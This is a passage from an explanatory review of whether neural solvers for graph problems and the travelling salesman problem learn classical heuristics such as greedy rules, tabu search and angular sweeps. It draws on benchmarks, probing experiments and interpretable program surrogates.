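Minimum vertex cover and maximum cut have no known best rule, unlike the problems Kong and colleagues chose. Both are NP-hard problems on graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some of the pairs. People tackle them with greedy rules and local search, which often work well but sometimes fail. A network also has more room to find its own method on these problems, because it can receive the graph itself instead of a few chosen numbers.

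### The classical rules on five nodes

A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge, and the goal is to find the smallest such set. For example, if the edges are corridors and a guard at a junction can watch every corridor that ends there, the goal is to watch all the corridors with the fewest guards. In maximum cut, the goal is to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

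The usual greedy rule for vertex cover, as *UniHetCO* (2026) describes it, adds the node with the highest degree (the most edges), deletes the edges that node covers and repeats until no edges remain. On a path of five nodes, A–B–C–D–E, nodes B, C and D all have degree 2, so the first step needs a tie-break.

- If it takes B, the edges C–D and D–E remain. D covers both, and the cover has two nodes, the fewest possible.
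- If it takes C, the edges A–B and D–E remain. They have no node in common, so the cover ends up with three nodes.

C is the worse choice because it breaks the graph into two pieces.

The greedy rule for maximum cut starts with every node on one side and keeps moving whichever node adds the most edges to the cut. Suppose it moves C first, which cuts two edges. Moving B next would cut A–B but put B and C back on the same side, for a gain of zero. Moving either A or E adds one edge, so the rule moves both and cuts all four edges.

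From other starting points, the result depends on whether the rule can move a node back. If A and B start on one side and the rest on the other, the cut contains only the edge B–C. Moving D across raises the cut to three edges. The only improvement left is to move A back, which gives four, so a rule that never moves a node back stays at three.

A greedy rule can get stuck even if it can reverse its moves. With B, C and E on one side, the cut is three and no single move improves it. Tabu search is a classical method for escaping such a position. It always makes the best move available, even one that gains nothing or loses edges, and then doesn't let the same node move again for some number of steps. Here it might move B, which leaves the cut at three. B can't move back immediately, and moving A now raises the cut to four.

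### How S2V-DQN chooses a node

In *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (2017), Dai, Khalil and colleagues kept the greedy procedure but replaced the hand-designed ranking of nodes with a trained network. Their system, S2V-DQN, adds one node at a time and never removes any. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Minimum Zero-Forcing Sets* (2026) applies it to another graph problem.

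1. Label every node v with x_v, which is 1 if the node is already in the solution and 0 otherwise. Give each node an embedding μ_v, a list of 64 numbers that start at zero.
2. Update all the embeddings at once, using each node's neighbours u and the edge weights w(v,u):

   new μ_v = relu( θ₁x_v + θ₂ Σ μ_u + θ₃ Σ relu(θ₄ w(v,u)) )

The θs are learned weights, and relu turns negative numbers into zero.
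3. Repeat the update until it has run five times for vertex cover or three times for maximum cut. Each round lets information travel one edge further.
4. Score each candidate by combining its own embedding with the sum of all the embeddings: Q(v) = θ₅ᵀ relu([θ₆ Σ μ_u, θ₇ μ_v]).
5. Add the candidate with the highest score, change its label to 1 and start again.

If all edges have weight 1, the last term of the update adds the same amount for each neighbour, so one round is enough for a node's embedding to encode its degree. A second round can add the number of neighbours already in the solution. Subtracting that number from the degree gives the node's number of uncovered edges. The classical greedy rule ranks nodes by this number, so a network of this design could easily represent the rule.

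Dai and colleagues trained the network with Q-learning, where Q(v) predicts the total reward from adding node v and continuing well afterwards. For vertex cover, each added node gives a reward of −1. For maximum cut, the reward is the change in the cut's value. Training moves each prediction towards the reward from the next one or more steps plus the highest prediction for the resulting state. Later rewards count in full, unlike in the system's travelling-salesman version, so both objectives are clean.

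On the five-node path, the correct predictions for vertex cover are −2 for B and D and −3 for A, C and E. A network that had learned them would never start with C, even though no node has a higher degree. Davidovich and colleagues prove that, for problems that meet certain conditions, choosing nodes by their exact values always builds an optimal solution. A network that follows the highest-degree rule therefore can't have learned the exact values.

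### What Dai and colleagues saw in the policy

For vertex cover, Dai and colleagues report that the policy favours nodes with many edges but gives up a little immediate coverage to keep the remaining graph connected. On the five-node path, this preference would break the tie correctly. For maximum cut, they report that the policy seldom picks nodes that would remove edges already in the cut, and that its first choice was not the node with the largest immediate gain.

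The evidence for these descriptions is a few step-by-step pictures: one for each problem, on a random 18-node graph, and one showing a vertex-cover run beside two greedy heuristics. In the first vertex-cover picture, the policy seemed to Dai and colleagues to take whichever node covered the most edges. The more detailed comparison with the greedy heuristics convinced them it was doing something cleverer. A few runs can suggest a rule like this but can't establish it. To test it, one would need to count, over many graphs, how often the policy passes up the highest-degree node and how often that node would have split the graph.

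Their score comparisons were systematic, with 1,000 test graphs for each setting, but neither vertex-cover baseline was the highest-degree rule. Each baseline repeatedly picked an uncovered edge and added both ends to the cover. The stronger one prefers edges whose ends have high degrees, and on the five-node path it would take B, C, D and E. On a network of 960 news sites and blogs, the smallest cover has 473 nodes. S2V-DQN found one with 474, while the stronger baseline's had 578. It is unclear how much of that gap would remain against the highest-degree rule.

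Set covering, where the goal is to choose the fewest groups that together contain every element, gives a closer comparison. The greedy baseline always takes the group with the most uncovered elements, which is the direct counterpart of taking the node with the most uncovered edges. The baseline's solutions were on average 3 per cent larger than the best known, and S2V-DQN's were 0.1 per cent larger, so S2V-DQN had not learned the greedy rule for set covering.

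How well the policies handled larger graphs depended on the problem and the type of graph. Dai and colleagues used Erdős–Rényi graphs, where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected, and Barabási–Albert graphs, where a few nodes have very many edges. A vertex-cover policy trained on Barabási–Albert graphs with 50 to 100 nodes stayed within 0.7 per cent of the best known covers on graphs with 1,000 to 1,200 nodes. For maximum cut on Erdős–Rényi graphs, the gap grew from about 1 per cent to 13 per cent with the same increase in size.

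### ECO-DQN and reversible choices

Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy reverse its earlier choices. Their system, ECO-DQN, is a classical local search in which a neural network chooses the moves. It starts from a random division of the nodes into two sets and moves one node to the other set at each step, for twice as many steps as there are nodes. It then returns the best cut it found.

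The network receives seven hand-designed observations. One is how much the cut would change if a given node moved, which the greedy rule uses to rank nodes. Another is the number of steps since that node last moved, which tabu search uses to ban recently moved nodes. The input therefore already contains the quantities both classical rules use, and the network only has to learn how to combine them.

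The objective is not fully clean either, because part of the reward hints at how to search. The main reward is the improvement over the best cut so far, with no penalty for moves that lower the cut. The agent also gets a small bonus for reaching a new local optimum, a division that no single move improves. Agents trained without the bonus did about as well on small graphs and worse on large ones.

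Barrett and colleagues measured the trained policy's behaviour over 100 graphs with 200 nodes each. It regularly passed up the move with the largest gain, sometimes lowered the cut, and moved the same nodes back and forth while seldom returning to a division it had already visited. Earlier in training, it revisited divisions far more often and found fewer local optima. These measurements are much better evidence than pictures of single runs. The behaviour resembles tabu search, but many other rules also search this way, and the measurements don't show how often the policy chooses the same move as tabu search.

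The scores below are shares of the best known cut. ECO-DQN was trained on random graphs with 200 nodes. In testing, it used 50 random starts on the 800-node graphs but only one on the largest.

| Test graphs | ECO-DQN | S2V-DQN | Reversible greedy | Add-only greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 125 nodes | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| G1–G10, 800 nodes | 0.996 | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.913 |
| G22–G32, 2,000 nodes | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.893 |

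Letting the agent undo moves was not enough to produce these results. When Barrett and colleagues kept the reversible moves but removed the extra observations, the agent did worse than S2V-DQN.

### Comparison with tabu search

Greedy rules are a weak baseline for a system that can search. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) introduced MaxCut-Bench, which runs learned and classical methods on the same collection of weighted and unweighted graphs. Its developers rewrote S2V-DQN to handle larger graphs and checked their version against pretrained models from Barrett's group. Tabu search beat every learned heuristic except ANYCSP, and the simple reversible greedy rule was competitive with S2V-DQN. The learned heuristics also performed worse on graphs unlike those they had trained on.

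The benchmark's developers also replaced ECO-DQN's graph network with a linear model that used two features of the kind tabu search relies on. The linear model scored about as well as the full network, which is the best evidence that a tabu-like rule is enough to produce ECO-DQN's results. This test compared only scores, so the trained network could still be choosing its moves in a more complicated way that earns no extra reward.

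ANYCSP can't literally be following tabu search, because it can change any number of variables in a single step. On maximum cut it could move half the nodes at once, while greedy and tabu search move one at a time. Tönshoff, Kisin and colleagues designed it for constraint satisfaction problems in general (*One Model, Any CSP*, 2022). They trained it with REINFORCE and rewarded only improvements on the best solution so far, with no bonus for local optima. When they instead rewarded the quality of every solution along the way, the policies tended to get stuck, because any step away from a local optimum immediately reduced the reward. So the learned method that beat tabu search had both the cleaner reward and more freedom in its moves. It is unclear which mattered more, since the systems also differ in their networks and training.

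Newer learned policies score higher, but newer results also show that readable rules can do better. In *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), a vertex-cover policy was trained by reward alone on graphs with 16 nodes. On graphs up to 64 times larger, it beat both an approximation algorithm and a version of itself trained on expert solutions. The approximation algorithm guarantees only that its cover is at most about 2.2 times the size of the smallest one, so beating it reveals little about how the policy compares with the highest-degree rule.

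*Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) uses trained policies to guide an automatic search for programs that people can read. The resulting programs found larger cuts than ECO-DQN on all seven sets of graphs, for example 718.0 against 703.4 on weighted Barabási–Albert graphs with 800 nodes. The comparison may understate ECO-DQN's performance, because ECO-DQN averaged 108.4 on the Physics graphs, where Barrett and colleagues had found the optimum every time by running it from repeated starts.

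### Random numbers in place of a network

The network may contribute little to a high score. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) tested this on the maximum independent set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. The nodes outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, so finding the smallest cover also gives the largest independent set. On the five-node path, the smallest cover is B and D, and the largest independent set is A, C and E.

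They examined a 2018 tree search by Li, Chen and Koltun, who trained its network on solved examples, not by reinforcement learning. The network gives each node a probability of belonging to the solution, and the search extends many partial solutions by adding the most probable nodes first. One classical routine shrinks the graph beforehand, and another improves finished solutions by local search.

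Böther and colleagues replaced the network's probabilities with random numbers. With the classical routines on, the results hardly changed. On a set of hard instances derived from logic problems, the average independent set had 426.25 nodes with the network and 426.48 with random numbers, although the random version also used a better method for managing its queue of partial solutions. With the routines off, random numbers gave slightly worse sets on small random graphs, which suggests that the network had learned something but the classical routines made it redundant.

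Learning What to Defer (LwD), a solver whose network was trained by reinforcement learning, produced noticeably worse solutions after the same replacement, so its results did depend on the network. But LwD ran without the two classical routines, and strong enough routines might have hidden its network's contribution too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that networks learn more from reinforcement learning than from solved examples.

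### Counting decisions

In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) counted how often learned policies make the greedy choice, as well as comparing scores. For independent set, the greedy rule adds the node with the lowest degree to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats. LTFT, a policy trained without solved examples by a method related to reinforcement learning, also adds one node at a time. The table gives the average size of the sets found on Erdős–Rényi graphs, including those found by ReduMIS, a classical solver that can undo its choices.

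| Nodes | Average degree | Greedy | LTFT | LwD | ReduMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.25 | 297.00 | 311.25 | 316.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.63 | 60.88 | 63.88 | 66.63 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.63 | 184.00 | 190.75 | 201.50 |

On the denser graphs, LTFT and the greedy rule make similar decisions and score almost the same. LTFT chose a node of the lowest available degree in more than 85 per cent of steps on nearly all graphs with an average degree of at least 30. Ties are unlikely to be the main reason for this agreement. They could account for some of it, since any lowest-degree node counts as a match, but they are more common on sparse graphs, where agreement was lower. LTFT also scored worse than the greedy rule on graphs where the two agreed less.

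This is strong evidence that LTFT came close to rediscovering the greedy rule on dense random graphs. But on one group of very dense Barabási–Albert graphs with 3,000 nodes, LTFT found sets of 223.88 nodes on average, compared with 141.00 for greedy and 500 for the best solvers. LTFT could not have been simply taking the lowest-degree node on these graphs.

LwD adds several nodes per step, so Wu and colleagues had to put the nodes of its finished solutions in order before comparing them with the greedy rule, which picks the lowest-degree node. They repeatedly removed the solution's lowest-degree node and its neighbours, checking each time whether any other node left in the graph had a lower degree. LwD's solutions often departed from the greedy choice in the first third of this order but mostly agreed with it after that. The best classical solvers showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues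 suggest that the greedy rule is short-sighted early on but very effective later. The order is a reconstruction, but an analysis of LwD's actual steps gave similar results.

An equal score is much weaker evidence than these counts. In Barrett and colleagues' tests on 800-node graphs, S2V-DQN reached 0.950 of the best known cut and the reversible greedy rule reached 0.947. But the greedy rule removes nodes it has already added and S2V-DQN never does, so they follow different procedures. The near-tie shows only that training gave S2V-DQN almost no advantage over a simple rule on those graphs.

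## The travelling salesman problem: how trained networks build a tour

Most of the evidence on vertex cover and maximum cut comes from scores. For the travelling salesman problem, researchers have also recorded the order in which trained networks visit the cities, read information out of the networks' activations, and changed those activations to see whether the networks choose a different next city.

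In most of these experiments, the cities on the round trip are random points in a square with sides of length 1. Four classical rules are useful for comparison:

- Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city.
- Convex-hull insertion starts with a loop through the outermost cities and inserts each remaining city where it adds the least length.
- An angular sweep turns a ray around a central point, like a clock hand, and visits the cities in the order in which the ray reaches them.
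- 2-opt starts from a finished tour and swaps two of its legs for two others whenever that makes the tour shorter. Uncrossing two legs always does, so a tour that 2-opt can't improve has no crossings.

### How AM and POMO choose the next city

The attention model (AM) of Kool and colleagues adds one city at a time to the end of the route. Its encoder runs once per problem, and its small decoder runs at every step.

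1. The encoder turns each city's coordinates into an embedding of 128 numbers. Three attention layers then update every embedding with a weighted mixture of information from the other cities.
2. The decoder combines the average of all the embeddings with those of the first city and the latest one. A further round of attention over the unvisited cities turns this into a query, q.
3. Each unvisited city j has a key, k_j, computed from its embedding. Its score is u_j = 10 × tanh(q·k_j / √128), which always lies between −10 and 10. Visited cities get no score.
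4. The probability of going to city j is proportional to e^(u_j). A city that scores 2 points more than another is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to come next.

The embeddings, which describe the map, stay fixed after the first step. The decoder chooses each city using these embeddings, the starting city, the current city and a record of which cities remain.

Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, kept this type of network and changed the training. Any city is an equally good place to start a round trip, but AM learns to favour particular starts. POMO instead builds one tour from each city, so a problem with 100 cities gives 100 tours. REINFORCE compares each tour's length with the average of all 100, and this average replaces AM's baseline. With the same network and a single tour per problem in testing, the new training cut the optimality gap on 100 cities from 3.51 to 1.07 per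 cent.

The reward in both cases depends only on tour length. A round trip is equally long in either direction, so going clockwise or anti-clockwise earns the same reward.

### Always the same way round

Early observations suggested that these networks work in a regular order. Kool and colleagues noticed in pictures of delivery routes that a version of AM trained on vehicle routing generally built them from the bottom of the map to the top. Kwon and colleagues remarked in a footnote that such networks choose nodes "in an orderly fashion".

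Askari and colleagues measured this order in 2026. They used the released versions of AM and POMO, trained on maps of 100 random cities, and always took the most likely next city. To track the direction of travel, they treated the start city as the centre and the first leg of the tour as the zero direction. If a is the arrow from the start to the second city, and v is the arrow from the start to a later city, the signed angle between them is

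θ = atan2(a_x v_y − a_y v_x, a_x v_x + a_y v_y).

For example, if the first leg runs from (0,0) to (1,0), a later city at (1,1) has an angle of +45 degrees, which is anti-clockwise. They let the angle run past 180 degrees and averaged it over many maps at each step. The average moved steadily clockwise for POMO and anti-clockwise for AM. The other solvers they tested had no consistent direction.

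A steady drift in angle is good evidence that each network travels in a fixed direction around its tour, but not that it visits cities in order of angle. A tour without crossings is a polygon, so over the whole tour the direction from the start city to the current city turns through the polygon's interior angle at the start city. In a polygon with 100 corners, interior angles average 176 degrees. Even the shortest possible tours would therefore show a steady drift if a solver always drew them the same way round. If the solver varied its direction, the drift would average roughly zero. A true angular sweep around a start city in the middle of the map would turn through nearly 360 degrees.

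The direction looks like an accident of training. AM and POMO have similar networks and the same objective, yet they turn in opposite directions, and the AM trained on vehicle routing has a mild clockwise tendency. This supports the view that many policies earn the same reward, although in a rather trivial way, since one direction is a mirror image of the other. It also shows a weakness of action agreement as a measure, because two policies could draw identical tours in opposite directions and disagree from the first move.

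One plausible reason training settles on one direction is that a fixed convention makes each decision easier. The decoder has no direct record of the order in which it visited earlier cities, but a network that always goes clockwise doesn't need to infer which way it was going.

### In and out between layers

The other half of the pattern is movement between the edge of the map and its interior. To measure it, Askari and colleagues removed the outermost cities, then the outermost of those that remained, and so on, which gave every city a depth. They divided the depths into equal bands and counted each trip that left the outermost band, passed the halfway depth and came back. With four bands, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 counts as one trip and 1, 2, 1 does not.

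AM and POMO made more of these deep trips than the other solvers, and the difference grew with the number of cities. Every good tour has to go inwards at some point to reach the interior cities. At 100 cities, POMO's tours were only 0.85 per cent longer than the optimum, so much of the back-and-forth at that size may be normal for short tours. The excess on larger maps is more informative because the networks' tours there are far from optimal.

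Askari and colleagues attribute the rigid pattern to the small decoder, which has little capacity to adapt to the cities around the current position. They also suggest that this rigidity is why POMO benefits so much from trying many starts and keeping the best tour. Each start gives the fixed pattern another chance to fit the map.

### Clustered cities and larger maps

To see what the training data contributed, Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on maps with clustered cities, keeping the network and learning algorithm the same. They then peeled each cluster separately and counted the deep trips inside it. The retrained network made more deep trips than the original POMO or any other solver in the comparison, and it kept its steady turning. They conclude that it treats each cluster as a separate small map, moving in and out within it before going on to the next.

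The table gives optimality gaps in per cent for single tours.

| Test map | AM | POMO | POMO retrained on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities, uniform | 4.35 | 0.85 | 3.18 |
| 100 cities, clustered | 41.40 | 7.00 | 2.61 |
| 500 cities, uniform | 20.95 | 34.01 | 24.56 |
| 500 cities, clustered | 51.78 | 43.54 | 24.71 |
| 1,000 cities, uniform | 34.82 | 51.84 | 36.95 |
| 1,000 cities, clustered | 75.53 | 66.42 | 37.36 |

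Both original networks do badly on maps unlike those in training. Askari and colleagues suggest that the fixed pattern forces needless jumps between clusters. After retraining, POMO kept its in-and-out movement within clusters and did better on clustered maps. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not test it by changing the pattern directly.

With 200 cities, the retrained POMO did worse than the original on six of the seven kinds of map tested, although it did better on all seven with 20, 500 or 1,000 cities.

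AM's results on 500 uniformly distributed cities are the best behavioural evidence for something like a sweep. Its tours had fewer than 5 crossings on average, compared with about 50 for POMO, and they visited the outermost cities in the wrong order on fewer than 1 per cent of maps. The tours went round the map in an orderly way but wasted distance inside it, and they were 21 per cent too long.

### Does the sweep match a textbook rule?

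It does not match an ordinary angular sweep, because that would produce much longer tours. If 100 cities are spread evenly over a disc with the same area as the square, the distances of two random cities from the centre differ by about 0.15 on average. Visiting the cities strictly by angle would therefore require moving about 15 units towards and away from the centre, before counting any movement around it. The shortest tours on the square average 7.76 units, and POMO's average 7.84.

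AM also can't be choosing the nearest city at every step, because its tours are much shorter than those of nearest neighbour. In Kool and colleagues' tests with 100 cities, nearest neighbour's tours were 24.7 per cent longer than the optimum and AM's were 4.5 per cent longer. A policy could still choose the nearest city at most steps and make exceptions only where that choice would lengthen the tour considerably. The networks don't match 2-opt either. AM's tours of 100 uniformly distributed cities contain about one crossing for every five tours, and 2-opt would remove it.

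Convex-hull insertion is harder to rule out. It visits the outermost cities in their order around the map, and AM and POMO almost always do the same on 100 uniformly distributed cities. This is only weak evidence that they use insertion, because every optimal tour also visits the outermost cities in that order. AM and POMO add cities only at the end of the route, but the encoder could in principle work out a tour by insertion before the decoder makes its first choice, and none of these measurements tests for that.

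The effect of problem size is more general evidence that the networks don't follow any of the textbook rules. Heuristics usually come closer to the optimum on small problems. Kool and colleagues found that the gap between nearest neighbour's tours and the optimum was 17.2 per cent with 20 cities and 24.7 per cent with 100. For farthest insertion, which adds the city farthest from the current tour, the gap was 2.4 per cent with 20 cities and 7.6 per cent with 100. Networks trained on 100 cities do worse on smaller problems. In Askari and colleagues' tests on uniform maps, POMO's gap rose from 0.85 per cent with 100 cities to 5.27 per cent with 20, and AM's rose from 4.35 to 8.20 per cent, which is worse than farthest insertion with 20 cities.

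Rotation is another useful test because it doesn't change the distances between cities, so each of the four rules gives the same tour if it starts from the same place. Askari and colleagues solved each map at six rotations. On 100 uniform cities, the difference between a map's best and worst gap averaged 1.7 percentage points for POMO and 4.8 for AM. Some of this difference may come from rotated cities landing outside the square used in training, and AM may also have chosen different starts. Kwon and colleagues avoided the first problem by using only the eight flips and quarter turns that keep the square in place. Keeping the best result over all eight versions cut POMO's gap from 0.46 to 0.14 per cent, so its tours depend on the map's orientation. Flips alone could account for part of that improvement, since a network that always travels clockwise may produce a different tour on a mirror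 image.

The sweep therefore only resembles a textbook rule. It describes the order in which AM and POMO build a tour, but not how they select which cities to place next to each other.

### What the embeddings contain

Zhang and colleagues looked for information that would help a network do better than nearest neighbour. They solved 10,000 random problems exactly and built the best nearest-neighbour tour for each. Each point where the two tours diverged gave them a positive and a negative example for a probe. If the optimal tour went from city 4 to city 3 and the nearest-neighbour tour went from city 4 to city 5, the embeddings of 4 and 3 were the positive example and those of 4 and 5 were the negative one. They confirmed the labels by checking that the best possible tour became longer when it had to include the nearest-neighbour leg or exclude the optimal one.

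They scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Embeddings | Linear probe | Probe with products of activations |
|---|---|---|
| AM, before attention | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| AM, after the encoder | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| POMO, after the encoder | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Distance alone also gave a score close to 0.5, so the probes must be using something more than distance. The starting embeddings contain all the coordinates, but the same probes performed very poorly on them, so the encoder has put information about good tours into a much more accessible form. Distances are easiest to read after a single attention layer, while information that distinguishes optimal choices from greedy ones builds up in later layers.

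These probes were trained on optimal tours, so they show what can be extracted from the embeddings when the right answers are known, not what AM or POMO uses. A network that builds near-optimal tours must somehow distinguish good choices from merely close ones, and many different procedures would leave that information in the embeddings.

A probe can detect only the properties a researcher chooses to test for. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, used a sparse autoencoder, which searches for recurring patterns that the researcher hasn't specified. They first trained a network of AM's type by reinforcement learning on 100 uniform cities, and recorded its final encoder embeddings on 100,000 problems. The autoencoder expands each embedding x into a list z = Wx + b that is four times as long, sets all but the largest tenth of the entries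 to zero, and tries to reconstruct x from the rest. Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable property.

Narad and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on ten overlaid maps. Some features responded to cities on the convex hull, some responded to cities in dense regions, and some divided the map along a line or curve, though nobody had given the network any of these concepts.

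The features may detect something simpler than their labels suggest. When cities are spread uniformly over a square, nearly all the outermost ones lie close to the edges, so a feature that responds to any city near an edge would look like a hull detector when plotted. Moving all the cities into a small patch at the centre would distinguish the two, because only a real hull detector would still pick out the outermost cities. Similarly, a feature that divides the map along a line may be little more than a coordinate. Narad and colleagues chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable the features looked, which favours tidy results.

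They describe their analysis as exploratory and "primarily correlational". They did not switch a feature off to see whether the network's next choice changed. Even if a feature were confirmed to detect the hull, that would not be evidence for hull insertion in particular, because any method of building good tours could benefit from knowing which cities are on the outside.

### LEHD, a network that looks ahead

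Askari and colleagues found a very different strategy in LEHD, which Luo, Lin and colleagues designed to handle larger maps (*Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, 2023). AM and POMO do most of their computation once, in the encoder. LEHD has only one encoder layer and several decoder layers, six in the version tested. At every step, the decoder recomputes the embeddings of the start, the current city and all the remaining cities.

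Luo and colleagues trained LEHD to reproduce pieces of optimal tours, with the length and direction of each piece picked at random, rather than to learn from tour length by reinforcement learning. They judged reinforcement learning impractical for such a heavy decoder because it has to build a whole tour before it gets a reward, which takes too much memory and computation. A simple explanation for LEHD's lack of a preferred direction of travel is that its training examples went both ways.

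To test whether LEHD looks ahead, Askari and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which city LEHD would visit a given number of steps later. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for probes on the second-to-last decoder layer, using maps of 100 cities.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 95.6 | 86.0 | 58.1 | 32.9 | 22.4 |
| Only where the next choice was not the nearest city | 83.4 | 68.4 | 39.4 | 30.1 | 19.7 |

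In LEHD's last layer, the probe's accuracy two steps ahead was 82 per cent. Askari and colleagues put the model's useful horizon at four to five steps. The second row of the table is a control. It covers cases where the next step doesn't go to the nearest city, so a probe that had only learned to follow nearest neighbour would always get that step wrong. For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the first step, but their encoders could still hold a plan in a form that these probes can't read.

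They then tested whether LEHD uses the information. Suppose its first choice is city A and its second choice is city B.

1. Force the network to go to B, let it continue, and note the cities it visits at steps two to five.
2. Return to the original decision and strengthen the embeddings of those later cities in the direction that the probes associate with a future visit. Leave A and B alone.
3. Measure how far the network's preference shifts from A towards B.

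The preference shifted towards B. Equally large changes in random directions, or changes to cities at other points on the route, had much less effect. At the strength used for the main result, the changes were about a quarter the size of the original embeddings.

Askari and colleagues also ran an experiment without probes, in which they moved the later cities on B's route closer together on the map. They chose cases where B already had a reasonable chance of being chosen. LEHD's preference again shifted towards B, while POMO's shifted much less. Together, these experiments are good causal evidence that LEHD's next choice depends on where it would go afterwards.

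Zhang and colleagues had already found that LEHD's final decision depends almost entirely on two of the 128 numbers in each city's last embedding. Keeping only those two raised its gap on 100 cities from 0.57 to 0.65 per cent, while setting both to zero raised it to 60 per cent. We can infer little from this about how LEHD reaches its decision. The network's last operation is a weighted sum that turns each embedding into a single score, so the two numbers may only store the finished answer.

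An experiment on the start city, where the tour must also end, provides the clearest contrast with POMO. Askari and colleagues replaced the start city's embedding partway through a tour with that of another visited city. They then scored how closely the order of the remaining cities matched the original order, using the longest sequence that appears in both. A score of 1 means the order did not change.

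When the substitute lay in nearly the same direction from the current city as the true start, LEHD's new route matched its old one with a score of 0.77. When the substitute lay in nearly the opposite direction, the score fell to 0.39, and the new route matched the reverse of the old one better, at 0.54. LEHD had often reversed direction to finish near the new end point. POMO scored about 0.96 whatever the substitute. A network that always goes round the map in the same direction has little use for the start's location, because its route returns there anyway.

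AM was affected more than POMO. In the earlier part of the tour, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.38 as the angle grew, although the new route never matched the reversed order better than the original. Swaps had less effect on AM when the researchers chose its starting point. So the decisions of two networks with similar designs and a shared sweeping pattern can still depend on different things.

LEHD also does far better on large maps. On 1,000 uniform cities its gap was 3.2 per cent, compared with 34.8 for AM and 51.8 for POMO. This comparison can't show that learning from a score produces rigid habits and learning from solved examples produces foresight, because LEHD differs from the other two in both training method and network design, and either could be responsible. Askari and colleagues acknowledge that they kept each network's original form of training because switching would have required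 substantial redesign. Separating the causes would require training AM on solved tours, or a heavy decoder on tour length alone.

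## Routing policies rewritten as readable rules

The experiments on AM, POMO and LEHD found tendencies, such as turning in one direction, but no rule for choosing the next city. Duan and colleagues tried to write such rules. Their method, Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks (EPB), approximates a trained network, called the teacher, with a surrogate made of short programs and a neural router. They used POMO and LEHD as teachers. Only POMO was trained by reinforcement learning, so its results matter most for the question of rediscovery.

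### A bank of programs and a router

Each program in the surrogate's bank gives every unvisited city a score, and the router gives each program a weight that depends on the current state. The surrogate chooses the next city in three steps:

1. Run every program and convert its scores into probabilities. A city's probability is proportional to e^(score/τ), where a small τ makes the top score dominate.
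2. Multiply each program's probabilities by its weight and add the results.
3. Go to the city with the highest total.

One program evolved for POMO gives a city the score −d + (1.5 + 2p)n. Here d is the city's distance from the current city, n is its distance from its nearest unvisited neighbour, and p is the share of the tour completed. The program favours isolated cities, which could require a long detour if left until later.

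Suppose a quarter of the tour is complete, so the score is −d + 2n. Add two invented programs: "nearest", which scores −d, and "outlying", which scores m − d, where m is the distance from the centre of the remaining cities. The candidates are A (d = 0.05, n = 0.04, m = 0.30), B (0.08, 0.20, 0.35) and C (0.15, 0.06, 0.55). With τ = 0.05 and made-up weights, the probabilities in per cent are:

| Program | Weight | A | B | C |
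|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| Isolated | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outlying | 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 89 |
| Weighted total | | 19 | 61 | 20 |

The surrogate goes to B. If the router had given the same three programs weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, A would have won with 42 per cent against 34 for B, so reading the programs isn't enough to predict the choice.

Training adjusts the router numerically to bring the surrogate's probabilities closer to the teacher's, while a language model rewrites the programs. To find the most useful failures, EPB multiplies a program's weight by the mismatch between its probabilities and the teacher's, counting only states where the program and the teacher have different top choices. If the teacher is certain of C, the mismatch is −ln of the probability that the program gave C. "Nearest" gets a failure score of 0.3 × 2.5 ≈ 0.8, "isolated" gets 0.5 ×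 7.0 = 3.5, and "outlying" gets zero because its top choice was also C. The language model receives each selected program's worst failures, diagnoses them in words and revises the code.

When progress stalls, the language model proposes new programs for states where every existing one fails. EPB also deletes programs whose removal makes almost no difference.

### Agreement with the networks

Duan and colleagues tested the surrogates on the travelling salesman problem and on capacitated vehicle routing. In vehicle routing, vehicles of limited capacity start from a depot, deliver to customers with different demands and return. The goal is to minimize the total distance.

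The table compares each surrogate with its teacher. "Single solution" means always taking the most likely next stop. "Search" means trying many solutions and keeping the best.

| Teacher and problem | Action agreement, % | Extra length, single solution, % | Extra length, search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, 50 cities | 94.8 | 3.02 | 0.03 |
| POMO, 100 cities | 94.1 | 3.79 | 0.07 |
| LEHD, 100 cities | 94.7 | 2.57 | 0.34 |
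| POMO, 50 customers | 85.8 | 2.88 | 1.13 |
| POMO, 100 customers | 86.5 | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| LEHD, 100 customers | 85.1 | 3.53 | 2.16 |

The surrogate agrees with POMO on 94.1 per cent of decisions, so it would disagree about six times per tour. Nearest neighbour alone matches about 83 per cent of local decisions in the high-quality 100-city tours that the study analysed. But nearest-neighbour tours were about 25 per cent too long in Kool and colleagues' tests, so the other 17 per cent of decisions matter a great deal. If the 83 per cent figure also holds for POMO's own decisions, the surrogate must match at least 65 per cent of the choices where POMO does not go to the nearest city.

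Coding agents using the language models GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 wrote and tuned single programs that agreed with the teachers on 84 to 86 per cent of travelling-salesman decisions, barely better than nearest neighbour. In vehicle routing, the EPB surrogates led the best alternative by 14 to 16 percentage points.

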